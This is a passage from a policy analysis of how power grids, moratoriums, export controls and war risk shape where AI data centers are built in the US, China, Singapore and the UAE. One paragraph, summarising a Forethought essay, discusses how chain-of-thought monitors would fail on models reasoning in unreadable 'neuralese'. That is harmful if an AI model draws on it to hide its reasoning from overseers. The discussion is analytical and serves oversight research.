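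Grid power is no quicker. Osmonbekov reports that US power projects that came online in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a connection to operating commercially. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules developers want. Local permission is another obstacle. Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* that voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026.

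These delays are more expensive because electricity is a small share of the total cost. If a developer has already bought the chips for a 1-gigawatt site, a year without power wastes $8 billion to $10 billion of the chips' and building's useful life, or 15 to 19 times the year's electricity bill. The developer can limit the loss by ordering chips later or installing them elsewhere, but then it falls behind competitors that have power.

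According to Arshad, the insurance broker Howden found that power to US data centers has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2%. Data centers used about 5% of that capacity in 2025. To keep to that share through 2030 at current growth rates, they would have to get up to 58% of their power, or roughly 110 gigawatts, from outside the grid. Howden considers this unlikely.

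This calculation is a poor forecast. Data centers' share of the grid need not stay at 5%, and the implied total of about 190 gigawatts is very high for one country. The IEA projects that all the world's data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Capacity has to exceed average use, but hardly by enough to explain the difference. Howden's number is more useful as a measure of how much would have to change. Data centers must take a larger share of the grid, build their own plants on an enormous scale, or grow more slowly, and they will probably do some of each.

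Epoch AI is probably right that power will not cap AI for long, at least for companies that can pay. But models are released every few months, so a delay of one or two years in opening a new site could leave a company short of computing for several launches. Each time, it would have to choose between testing, research and customers.

### Bring your own power

Some states now require data centers to supply their own electricity, which the industry calls "bring your own power". According to Arshad, Delaware was the first to do so, in August 2026. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of xAI's parent company, SpaceX, voluntarily made a similar promise to President Trump. She told him that SpaceX would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the main source for Colossus 2 and do the same for every additional data center.

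The cost should not deter the largest companies. A site that runs on its own gas plant needs spare capacity, so 1 gigawatt of demand requires 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines. At an assumed $2,000 per kilowatt, the turbines cost $2.6 billion to $3.4 billion, or 5% to 9% of the data center's cost. Getting the turbines is harder than paying for them, so a rule of this kind, like the Texas pathway for on-site generation, favors companies that have already ordered them. The rule's effect also depends heavily on whether a state accepts a contract with a distant plant, which would still need lines to deliver its power.

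Orbital data centers would avoid both the grid and conflicts with neighbors. SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose, and Google has announced plans for two test satellites by early 2027. In a suitable orbit, panels receive sunlight almost continuously. Cooling is harder because, without air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can lose it only by radiation. One gigawatt of computing would need about 2.5 square kilometers of panels at 30% efficiency and more than one square kilometer of two-sided radiators at room temperature. Free sunlight would save about $526 million a year on electricity, but the equipment costs $8 billion to $10 billion a year, so the savings would leave little to pay for launches and for chips that no technician can reach. The stronger argument for orbit is that it might be faster than waiting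 for a grid connection, but that requires cheap launches on a scale that no company has achieved.

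## Moratoriums in New York and Singapore, and the proposed US freeze

Developers can get around a slow grid with on-site turbines or distant sites, but neither helps once a government stops issuing permits. New York stopped issuing them for large data centers in July 2026, and Singapore did the same from 2019 to 2022. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a freeze across the United States. Most supporters of the state and local measures are worried about bills, water and their neighborhoods. The national proposal is also meant to hold AI back until there are rules for it.

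### New York's order

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered New York's environmental agency to stop issuing discretionary permits for data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more. Two months earlier, she had said she was not considering a moratorium. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* that the scale of 30 pending applications helped change her mind. By May, the state's grid operator had nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in its queue, more than 8 gigawatts of which had arrived in 2025.

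New York's order is narrower than the ban on building described in ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), projects can go ahead if the state had accepted their applications as complete before July 14 or if they need only local permits. The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental review of the whole industry, which Governor Hochul expects to take about a year, though the order sets no deadline. The state published a draft scope for the review on September 17, and *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) lists water supplies, air quality, noise and public health among its subjects. According to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026), 56 legislators have asked for a longer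 comment period and hearings around the state. Granting their request could lengthen the pause.

The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for up to One Year* notes that this covers some university facilities and Empire AI, a consortium that runs shared computers for academic research. New York therefore considers what the computers are used for, which Texas does not. University researchers who study AI safety could still get a large new cluster. The exemption doesn't help an AI company's own safety team if it shares buildings with the company's commercial products.

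Some of the affected projects faced other delays. In June, a 300-megawatt data center planned for Tonawanda, near Buffalo, was already on hold because of the grid operator's backlog, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026). A year without permits may delay such a project little or not at all.

The state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June. It would cover data centers of 20 megawatts or more, stop them from opening as well as from being built, and require them to produce their own energy, some of it renewable. The pause would last one year, but the report meant to guide the new rules is due no sooner than 18 months after the bill becomes law. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* that on December 2 the bill had not yet reached Hochul, who has until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

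Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's order to the bill. Hochul says data centers will in any case have to bring their own power or pay a premium for electricity. Her administration also suggests they give the host community $1 million in benefits for each megawatt. By the IEA's figures, these benefits would add only 2% to 2.5% to the cost of a cutting-edge AI data center.

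### Maine's veto and the local bans

Maine nearly imposed a moratorium first. In April its legislature passed one on data centers above 20 megawatts, to last until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it didn't exempt a project at a former mill in the town of Jay, and said she would have signed it with that exemption. Her successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause, so the bill may well return.

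By June, legislators in 14 states had proposed moratoriums. The Rockefeller Institute of Government lists the size at which each would apply.

| Smallest data center covered | States |
|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | Virginia |
| 5 megawatts | South Carolina |
| 20 to 25 megawatts | Maine, New York, Pennsylvania |
| 50 megawatts | South Dakota |
| 100 megawatts | Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont, Wisconsin |
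| No size given | Georgia, Maryland, Michigan, New Hampshire |

A 100-megawatt threshold would allow sites that serve models to millions of users, while Virginia's would apply to a building with half a dozen Nvidia Blackwell racks. Only the Maine and New York bills had passed.

Towns have moved faster than states. Lysander, near Syracuse, approved a six-month moratorium in May after more than 350 residents came to a meeting about a proposed 300-megawatt site. Groton in Connecticut, Peculiar in Missouri and Bangor in Maine have also adopted moratoriums or bans.

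Data centers then lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures in the November elections. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) count measures in 10 states, while *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts 13. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Ten of its cities and villages wrote restrictions on very large data centers into their charters, several with more than 70% of the vote. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a site of up to 1.4 gigawatts, residents recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed it.

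These votes took place where opponents were organized enough to get a measure on the ballot, so the 40 out of 41 result is not representative of the country. But opposition does seem to be very broad. In an NBC exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. It is less clear how much they care. In the same poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, while in a Quinnipiac poll of New York, only 2% named AI data centers as the most important issue in the race for governor.

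It may still determine where companies can build. Gina Hinojosa, who unseated Governor Abbott in Texas, wants a moratorium until the state passes new laws, which goes further than Abbott's audit. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has also called for a pause. Stanciuc quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity.

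### Do data centers raise household bills?

Estimates of how data centers affect electricity prices depend on which price is measured and when. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) simulated US wholesale markets hour by hour and plant by plant. They found that existing data centers had raised wholesale prices, which utilities pay generators, by 2% to 6% on average and by much more around the main clusters. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) examines retail rates between 2015 and 2024 and finds that 10% more data center capacity slightly lowered residential prices, by about 0.4%. Simply comparing areas with and without data centers would be misleading, because developers choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. The study therefore uses instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate growth that did not depend on expected prices.

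Both results can be right, because households pay for the network that delivers electricity as well as for the electricity itself. A new data center raises the price of electricity, because more expensive plants have to run in busy hours, but it also pays a share of the fixed cost of lines and substations. The second effect can easily be larger when a grid has capacity to spare, but that is less likely when utilities have to build quickly.

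*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models that second situation for Texas, where 371 announced projects would add 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for 32%. New gas plants near the data centers would cut the increase to 0.92 cents.

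Making data centers pay for their own power lines, as some politicians promise, would address only about a third of the increase. Requiring them to bring new generation would do more, if developers can get the turbines. Data centers are also not the only reason bills are rising. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* also cites storm recovery, grid upgrades, fuel prices and regulation, in a mix that differs by region. The evidence that data centers will raise bills is stronger than the evidence that they explain past increases, and a state could address much of the complaint without stopping construction.

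### Singapore and Johor

If a government stops construction, developers may go elsewhere, and Singapore is the most useful test of this so far. In 2019 its government stopped approving new data centers, without a formal announcement. Data centers used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020, and the small island has little room for solar panels and imports nearly all its fuel. Projects that already had approval went ahead, so capacity kept growing during the pause.

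Singapore's government reopened applications in 2022 but has since rationed new capacity through competitions. The first offered about 60 megawatts and limited each applicant to between 10 and 30. Applicants needed the highest green building certificate, a strong case for their economic contribution, and a PUE of 1.3 or better, which is difficult in a tropical climate. More than 20 applied. In 2023 the government split about 80 megawatts among Microsoft, the American operator Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership of AirTrunk and TikTok's parent company ByteDance. In 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more. A second competition, which opened in December 2025, offers at least 200 megawatts and requires green energy for half of a site's power.

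Meanwhile, data center capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to 1.6 gigawatts in 2024, according to the research firm DC Byte. That count includes sites under construction and some that were only planned. Operators also built on Batam, an Indonesian island a short ferry ride from Singapore. GDS is a good example of displacement because it developed sites in both places while competing for a share of Singapore's rationed capacity.

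The 2022 competition allows a rough estimate of how much of Johor's growth came from Singapore's limits. Twenty applicants asking for 10 to 30 megawatts each would have requested 200 to 600 megawatts. Singapore awarded 80, leaving 120 to 520 megawatts of unmet demand. If all of it went to Johor, it would explain between 8% and 33% of the 1.6 gigawatts. The true share could be higher, since the rules probably discouraged some companies from applying and kept others from asking for more. It could also be lower, because some rejected applicants may have built in other countries or not at all.

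Most of the rest probably has other causes. Land and power are cheaper in Johor, and Malaysia courted the industry. Much of the growth came after 2022, when demand for AI rose sharply worldwide and Chinese companies were looking for places outside China to rent Nvidia's chips. Singapore could hardly have accommodated all 1.6 gigawatts under any policy, since that is about a fifth of its peak electricity demand.

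Singapore used its scarce permits to get efficient buildings and companies it wanted. A government with scarce permits could also require safety testing or reserve some computing for research. But Singapore had only 80 megawatts to offer, and developers would probably have chosen Johor if it had added such requirements. A country with a much larger share of the world's data centers could require more.

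### A national freeze as a safety measure

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would stop construction of new AI data centers and upgrades to existing ones until Congress passes laws on AI product safety, jobs, utility bills and the environment. It would also ban the export of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Sanders has cited both danger to human survival and economic harm. Congress has not passed the bill.

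The best argument for a freeze is that data centers are the easiest part of AI to control. A gigawatt data center takes years to build, needs chips that very few companies can make, and is visible from orbit, whereas a new algorithm can spread in an afternoon without any inspector noticing. Legislators can block construction without having to define a dangerous model or measure intelligence. A freeze would also give them time to write rules, and give researchers time to study models before much larger ones replace them. It might even lead AI companies to support regulation, since they could not build again until Congress acted.

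Critics reply that the freeze would leave every existing data center running. A company could move computing from customers to research, or from old products to its next model, and keep improving its software. The growth rates given earlier allow a rough calculation. AI data centers used about 50% more electricity in 2025, or roughly 0.6 of a doubling. Epoch AI has estimated that chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, which adds 0.5 of a doubling. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, software adds another 1.5 doublings, for a total of 2.6 a year.

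A one-year freeze on new buildings would remove 0.6 of these, a delay of about three months. If it also stopped companies from installing better chips in old buildings, the delay would be about five months. These estimates are probably too low, because researchers need computing to test new algorithms, and software progress would slow if they had less of it. Still, they support the critics' view that each year of a freeze would delay progress by much less than a year.

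Whether those months would make AI safer depends on who uses them. The published scope of New York's review includes water, noise and electric bills, but not the behavior of AI models. A freeze also makes computing scarcer, so it could limit the safety research it is supposed to make time for. Congress could prevent this by exempting computing for safety research, much as New York exempts universities, but someone would have to check that companies used the exempt machines for that research.

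Construction could also move abroad. The Gulf states and others are eager to host it, and a US freeze would push away far more than Singapore's did. The bill's export ban is meant to prevent this. The ban would be a serious obstacle as long as the best chips come from American companies, but it would not stop China from building with its own chips. Some critics would rather have powerful AI developed in a country with a free press and established safety researchers, and they think the only pause worth having is an international one with inspections.

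The last objection is political. Much of the opposition to data centers comes from worries about water and bills, some of them exaggerated. Critics fear that if safety advocates join that campaign, opponents of later safety laws will dismiss them as left-wing environmentalism. Events in 2026 only partly support this. Abbott, a Republican, imposed the Texas pause, and a 76% majority in the exit poll must include many Republicans. In New York, however, the Republican candidate for governor, Bruce Blakeman, campaigned against Hochul's moratorium. I give more weight to the risk that the coalition falls apart once its members get what they want. A company can resolve most of the neighbors' complaints by bringing its own power and cooling its chips with little water, without making its models any safer.

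### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused potential that builds up during a pause. Chips keep improving while no one may install them, and companies have money and half-finished plans waiting. When the freeze ends, they all build at once. At the rates above, AI hardware grows by a factor of about 2.1 a year, so to return to that trend one year after a two-year freeze, companies would have to multiply their hardware by about nine in that year. Models might then improve faster than anyone could test them.

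There is good reason to doubt that the rebound would be so fast, because turbines and grid connections take a long time to get. Companies could fill the gap in a year only if they had prepared for it, but they probably would. A freeze on data centers does not necessarily stop anyone from building substations or ordering turbines, so a developer could spend two years lining up power for the day it ends. Chipmakers, however, might put off new factories because they would have fewer customers, and that would slow the rebound.

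A more basic reply is that companies that catch up only get back to where they would have been without a freeze, so each new level of AI would still arrive later than it otherwise would, or at worst at the same time. But the levels would follow one another more quickly. The real disagreement may be over whether the delay matters more than the faster pace. People who mainly fear that rules and research won't be ready by a given date should welcome the delay, while those who expect to learn from small failures before large ones should worry about the pace, because a warning from one model is of little use if its successor is already running.

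Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses the overhang argument to criticize a plan by the AI Futures Project, another research group. Under that plan, the United States and China would pause software progress around 2030, just before AI systems could rapidly improve themselves, but would keep building data centers. The extra computing would help researchers make AI safe, but it would also speed up AI development if the deal collapsed.

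The essay estimates that total computing would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes self-improvement about five times faster. A collapse in 2033, after two tenfold increases, would therefore make self-improvement 25 times faster, and a year of change would take about two weeks. By 2040, after four tenfold increases, it would be about 600 times faster, and the same change could take less than a day.

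The data centers themselves therefore add to the risk, and Forethought leans toward pausing hardware first, mainly because that choice is easier to undo. A government can lift a freeze on construction, but once companies have built thousands of data centers, it will find it very hard to make anyone destroy them. The plan does rely on each country being able to threaten to destroy the other's data centers if it cheats, and Forethought doubts that either would follow through, given the enormous harm to itself.

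The Forethought essay acknowledges that a hardware pause would have drawbacks. Developers with plenty of computing power can run large models that reason in readable text, but those without it have more reason to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that people cannot read. Monitors that read a model's chain of thought would not work on these smaller models. Hidden projects can also get hold of leaked software secrets more easily than they can get data centers. If Forethought is right, a building freeze could push companies toward designs that are harder to oversee.

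Forethought envisions a ban on new computing and chip factories, followed by slow and controlled progress in software. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would bind only the United States and would not restrict software, so the essay should not be counted as an endorsement of it. The bill would prevent some growth in US computing capacity, while chips improved and other countries kept building.

### What evidence would separate the sides

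New York can provide a better test of displacement than Singapore did. Researchers could follow each project in its 12-gigawatt queue and record whether the same developer requests a similar amount of power in Pennsylvania or Ohio within a year or two. Because developers are building more in general, researchers would need to compare these requests with those from developers that had no project in New York. If most of the projects reappear, a state moratorium mainly moves projects elsewhere. Testing a national freeze would require the same comparison across countries, using chip shipments as well as permits.

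Evidence on reallocation would have to come from the companies. If a company loses a planned site for a year and still releases its next model on schedule, critics are right that existing computing is enough, while a late release would strengthen the supporters' case. Data on how the company divided its machines between customers, training and safety work before and after the delay would be even more useful, but no state now asks companies for it.

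The overhang argument can be tested by measuring how fast construction grows after a pause ends. Singapore's experience cannot settle the question because the country tightly rationed new capacity when it reopened. Texas and New York may provide a better test if they lift their pauses without rationing. A burst of construction that outpaced building in similar states that never paused would support the critics, especially if developers had acquired turbines and grid connections during the pause. If construction resumes at its old pace, equipment and the grid were probably already limiting it, and a freeze would delay AI without a dangerous rebound.

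## China and the Gulf: plentiful electricity, restricted chips

If a moratorium or a crowded grid keeps a developer out of one country, the developer can look for power in another. China and the Gulf states have plenty of electricity and want data centers, but US export controls on advanced chips make it hard for them to get the best accelerators. They are test cases for how much cheap, quickly available power is worth to a country that cannot freely buy the chips to use it.

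### Electricity ahead of demand

The Chinese state pays for power plants and lines before the demand exists and accepts that some will stand idle, whereas American utilities generally build after customers have asked for power. *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) cites figures from David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity. Each year China adds more electricity demand than Germany consumes. Its reserve margin, the generating capacity beyond peak demand, is 80% to 100%, while regional grids in the United States typically have about 15%. A Chinese grid with a peak demand of 100 gigawatts would therefore have at least 80 gigawatts to spare, and a 1-gigawatt data center would barely strain it. An American grid of the same size would have about 15 gigawatts, which must be kept for breakdowns and extreme weather.

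China's margin is smaller in practice because it counts solar panels and wind turbines at full output. They make up nearly half of the country's roughly 3,900 gigawatts of capacity, and the panels produce nothing after sunset. Many provinces rationed power in 2021 when coal ran short, and Sichuan closed factories in 2022 when a drought cut its hydropower. But China added more than 500 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, and Fishman points out that the country can run idle coal plants if renewable projects fall behind.

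Much of the new wind and solar power is in the north and west, far from the coastal cities. China connects the two with ultra-high-voltage lines, some more than 2,000 kilometers long, and the utility State Grid plans to invest 4 trillion yuan (about $570 billion) between 2026 and 2030. Since 2022 a national program has also steered data centers toward inland hubs near the power plants. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some inland provinces, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, were cutting power bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips, but not for those that use Nvidia's.

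### Huawei's system and Nvidia's

That discount makes sense because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. In April 2025 Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, introduced the CloudMatrix 384, a competitor to Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. The table gives the main figures from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second.

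| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Computation (16-bit) | 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Total power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |
| Energy per trillion operations | 0.81 joules | 1.87 joules | 2.3 |
| Power per TB/s of bandwidth | 252 watts | 455 watts | 1.8 |

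Huawei's Ascend 910C chip does about a third of the work of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, and Huawei makes up for this by using more than five times as many. Nvidia can fit its 72 chips into one rack and connect them with copper wires. Huawei's chips fill 12 racks, with four more for switches, so it needs 6,912 optical transceivers to carry data between them as light. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), Nvidia announced a 256-chip optical design in 2022 but dropped it because it was expensive, used a lot of power and was unreliable. Huawei could choose an optical design because China has power to spare and a strong networking equipment industry.

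The extra electricity costs little compared with the data center itself. One Huawei CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts, while Nvidia racks that matched its performance would draw 242. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the price Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions, the additional 317 kilowatts cost about $156,000 a year. By the IEA's figures, a 242-kilowatt AI data center costs $10 million to $12 million, so five years of extra electricity would add 6% to 8% to that cost. If Huawei's customer paid half the normal price for electricity, its bill would be only about 15% higher than that of an Nvidia user who paid full price.

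The CloudMatrix's power disadvantage should also be smaller for inference than for training. When a model writes an answer, the chips must repeatedly read its parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Huawei's system needs 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same computing speed, but 1.8 times as much for the same memory bandwidth.

### Where cheap power stops helping

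A gigawatt of GB200 racks contains about 500,000 Blackwell chips. Matching their performance with Huawei's CloudMatrix systems would take 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips and 2.3 gigawatts of power. The Chinese grid could easily supply that much power, but Huawei could barely have made that many chips in 2025.

Each 910C combines two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Patel and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made 2.9 million of these dies for Huawei, enough for 1.45 million chips. Huawei obtained many of them through another company despite US sanctions. It had also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million chips. These supplies, built up over years, could therefore provide about as much computing power as 1 gigawatt of Nvidia's racks. In the IEA's central case, the world adds roughly 25 gigawatts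 of AI servers a year.

Production within China adds to this. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC, the largest Chinese chip manufacturer, was expanding to nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month, though many of its chips were defective. CXMT, a memory maker, was still a year from producing high-bandwidth memory in volume. Inefficient chips use more of both wafers and memory. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that a CloudMatrix needs about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area of an Nvidia system for the same performance. Cheap electricity makes up for the extra power that inefficient chips use, but not for the extra wafers and memory they need.

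Huawei's newer systems rely even more on large numbers of chips, which makes chip production more important. In September 2025 the company announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the end of 2026, with 8,192 chips and Huawei's own high-bandwidth memory. Each chip is expected to perform about a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, a fifth of what a Blackwell chip does. If Huawei can build many of these systems, a Chinese developer will have a very large machine in one place.

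Software is another limit. Developers have written most AI programs for Nvidia's chips and must adapt them to CANN, Huawei's software platform, to run them on Huawei's chips. Huawei has made progress, at least for inference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which Tom's Hardware summarizes, reports that the company ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at 1.29 tokens (word fragments) a second for each teraflop of computing power, more than a leading software package achieved on Nvidia chips. The paper also has a section on how well the hardware suits DeepSeek's models, so other designs may gain less. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that most Chinese models are still designed for Nvidia chips but that developers have already trained some on domestic ones.

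### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia chips could legally rent them in Malaysia, which contributed to Johor's growth. Export controls did not cover these rentals because the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export. BIS confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

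A new rule closed most of this route on November 19. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a license if they know a data center will use their chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

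TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A Blackwell chip that performs 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 40,000, so 300 of them reach the threshold. They fill a little over four racks and draw about 600 kilowatts. A Chinese developer that stayed below the limit everywhere would need more than 300 separate data centers to hold 100,000 of these chips. It could hardly train one model on them without linking the sites, and linked data centers count as one.

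The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), it exempts companies with US headquarters if the exporters file monthly reports, and it also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Johor while a Malaysian competitor waits for a license. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

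The first reported effects are delays. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An unnamed source attributed this partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing. These companies are short of chips and training data, although China has spare electricity. A delay might give a developer more time for safety tests or tempt it to skip them to catch up. No report so far shows how Z.AI handled its tests.

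The chips remain in use. Asian data centers have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 soon afterward, The Business Times reports. A 7% drop suggests that other buyers want most of the chips that Chinese companies may have to give up. The Chinese government has also contributed to the country's shortage. Graylin notes that it requires approval for purchases of Nvidia's H200, even though the United States now allows some sales.

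### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), by contrast, accepted American conditions in return for American chips. In May 2025 the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with a 1-gigawatt first phase, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati company G42 is developing that phase, a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners.

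As of December 8, 2026, G42 had completed two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts, according to Nagraj (2026) in *UAE–US AI Campus*. The site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before regular use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. This means 4% of the planned capacity had been built, and apparently none was in normal service.

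The UAE's main advantage is speed. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries, not including China. Getting from approval to operation takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. A one-year delay would cost an American site about $550 million over its life, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled.

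The UAE's grid is also much smaller than China's. The full 5-gigawatt campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The same load would be about 0.3% of China's peak demand.

US policy controls how quickly the campus can fill with computers. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for Nvidia chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about 2 kilowatts each, they would use 70 megawatts, a third of the two finished buildings' capacity. G42 needs further licenses for the rest of the campus's chips, and a later administration could refuse them.

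Heat is a manageable problem. Summer afternoons in Abu Dhabi often exceed 40°C, and a dry radiator can't cool water below the temperature of the air around it, so a site without evaporative cooling needs chillers for much of the summer. If the chillers raised the PUE from 1.2 to 1.4, a site with a fixed power supply would have 14% less power for its computers. Removing 1 gigawatt of heat by evaporation would take about 36 million liters of water a day. The UAE has little fresh water, but it can desalinate seawater using about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per thousand liters. Supplying the site this way would take only about 5 megawatts, or 0.5% of that gigawatt. However, evaporation is less effective in humid coastal air, and a site that relied on it would depend on a desalination plant as well as a power plant.

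### War risk

In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has come under attack.

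The Straits Times reports that the UAE now expects to finish the first phase roughly as planned and to spread the rest of the campus across the country. Officials have considered air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and underground or mountain sites for sensitive data. G42 says the work is progressing as planned. Spreading out the campus should do little harm to training if the operators connect the sites with fast links, as Microsoft did with its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

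The likely changes also include more backup power and cooling. The threat of missile strikes led one developer to consider adding spare capacity despite the higher cost. Owners would bear much of the loss from a strike, so they have a stronger reason to pay for protection against it than against harm an AI model might do to strangers.

Insurance can cost more than electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war coverage in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for each $100 million insured. At that rate, covering a $30 billion site would cost $1.5 billion, almost three times its yearly electricity bill. The model uses lower premiums. In its short-war scenario, with a six-month delay and a premium of 0.5% of capital spending, the UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States. In a longer war, with a one-year delay and a 1% premium, the UAE falls 7.8% behind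 and ranks sixth.

War could also interrupt the fuel supply. The UAE generates most of its electricity from natural gas and gets some of that gas through an undersea pipeline from Qatar, so damage in either country could reduce the power available to every site, even if the buildings withstand attack. The UAE's nuclear plant, which supplies about a quarter of its electricity, does not need the pipeline. The state companies Masdar and EWEC are also building a project that will not need it, with 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries designed to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock.

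### Which safety rules apply

China requires more testing before release than the UAE does. Developers must pass a government review before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. The standard covers political content, discrimination, privacy and similar risks. These tests examine what a model writes and are a poor guide to whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or itself evade human control. Developers can also train a model and use it internally without the review.

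The UAE has relied mainly on voluntary principles, including a 2024 AI charter. The American conditions that The Straits Times describes deal with China and investment, and do not require model testing.

Moving computers to Abu Dhabi would change few of a large American developer's obligations. The European Union's AI Act applies to models that companies sell in the EU, wherever they trained them, and China's review applies to services for the Chinese public. OpenAI would therefore have the same duties under both if it moved a model from Texas to the UAE. The new US chip rule similarly depends on both where the customer has its headquarters and where the chips are.

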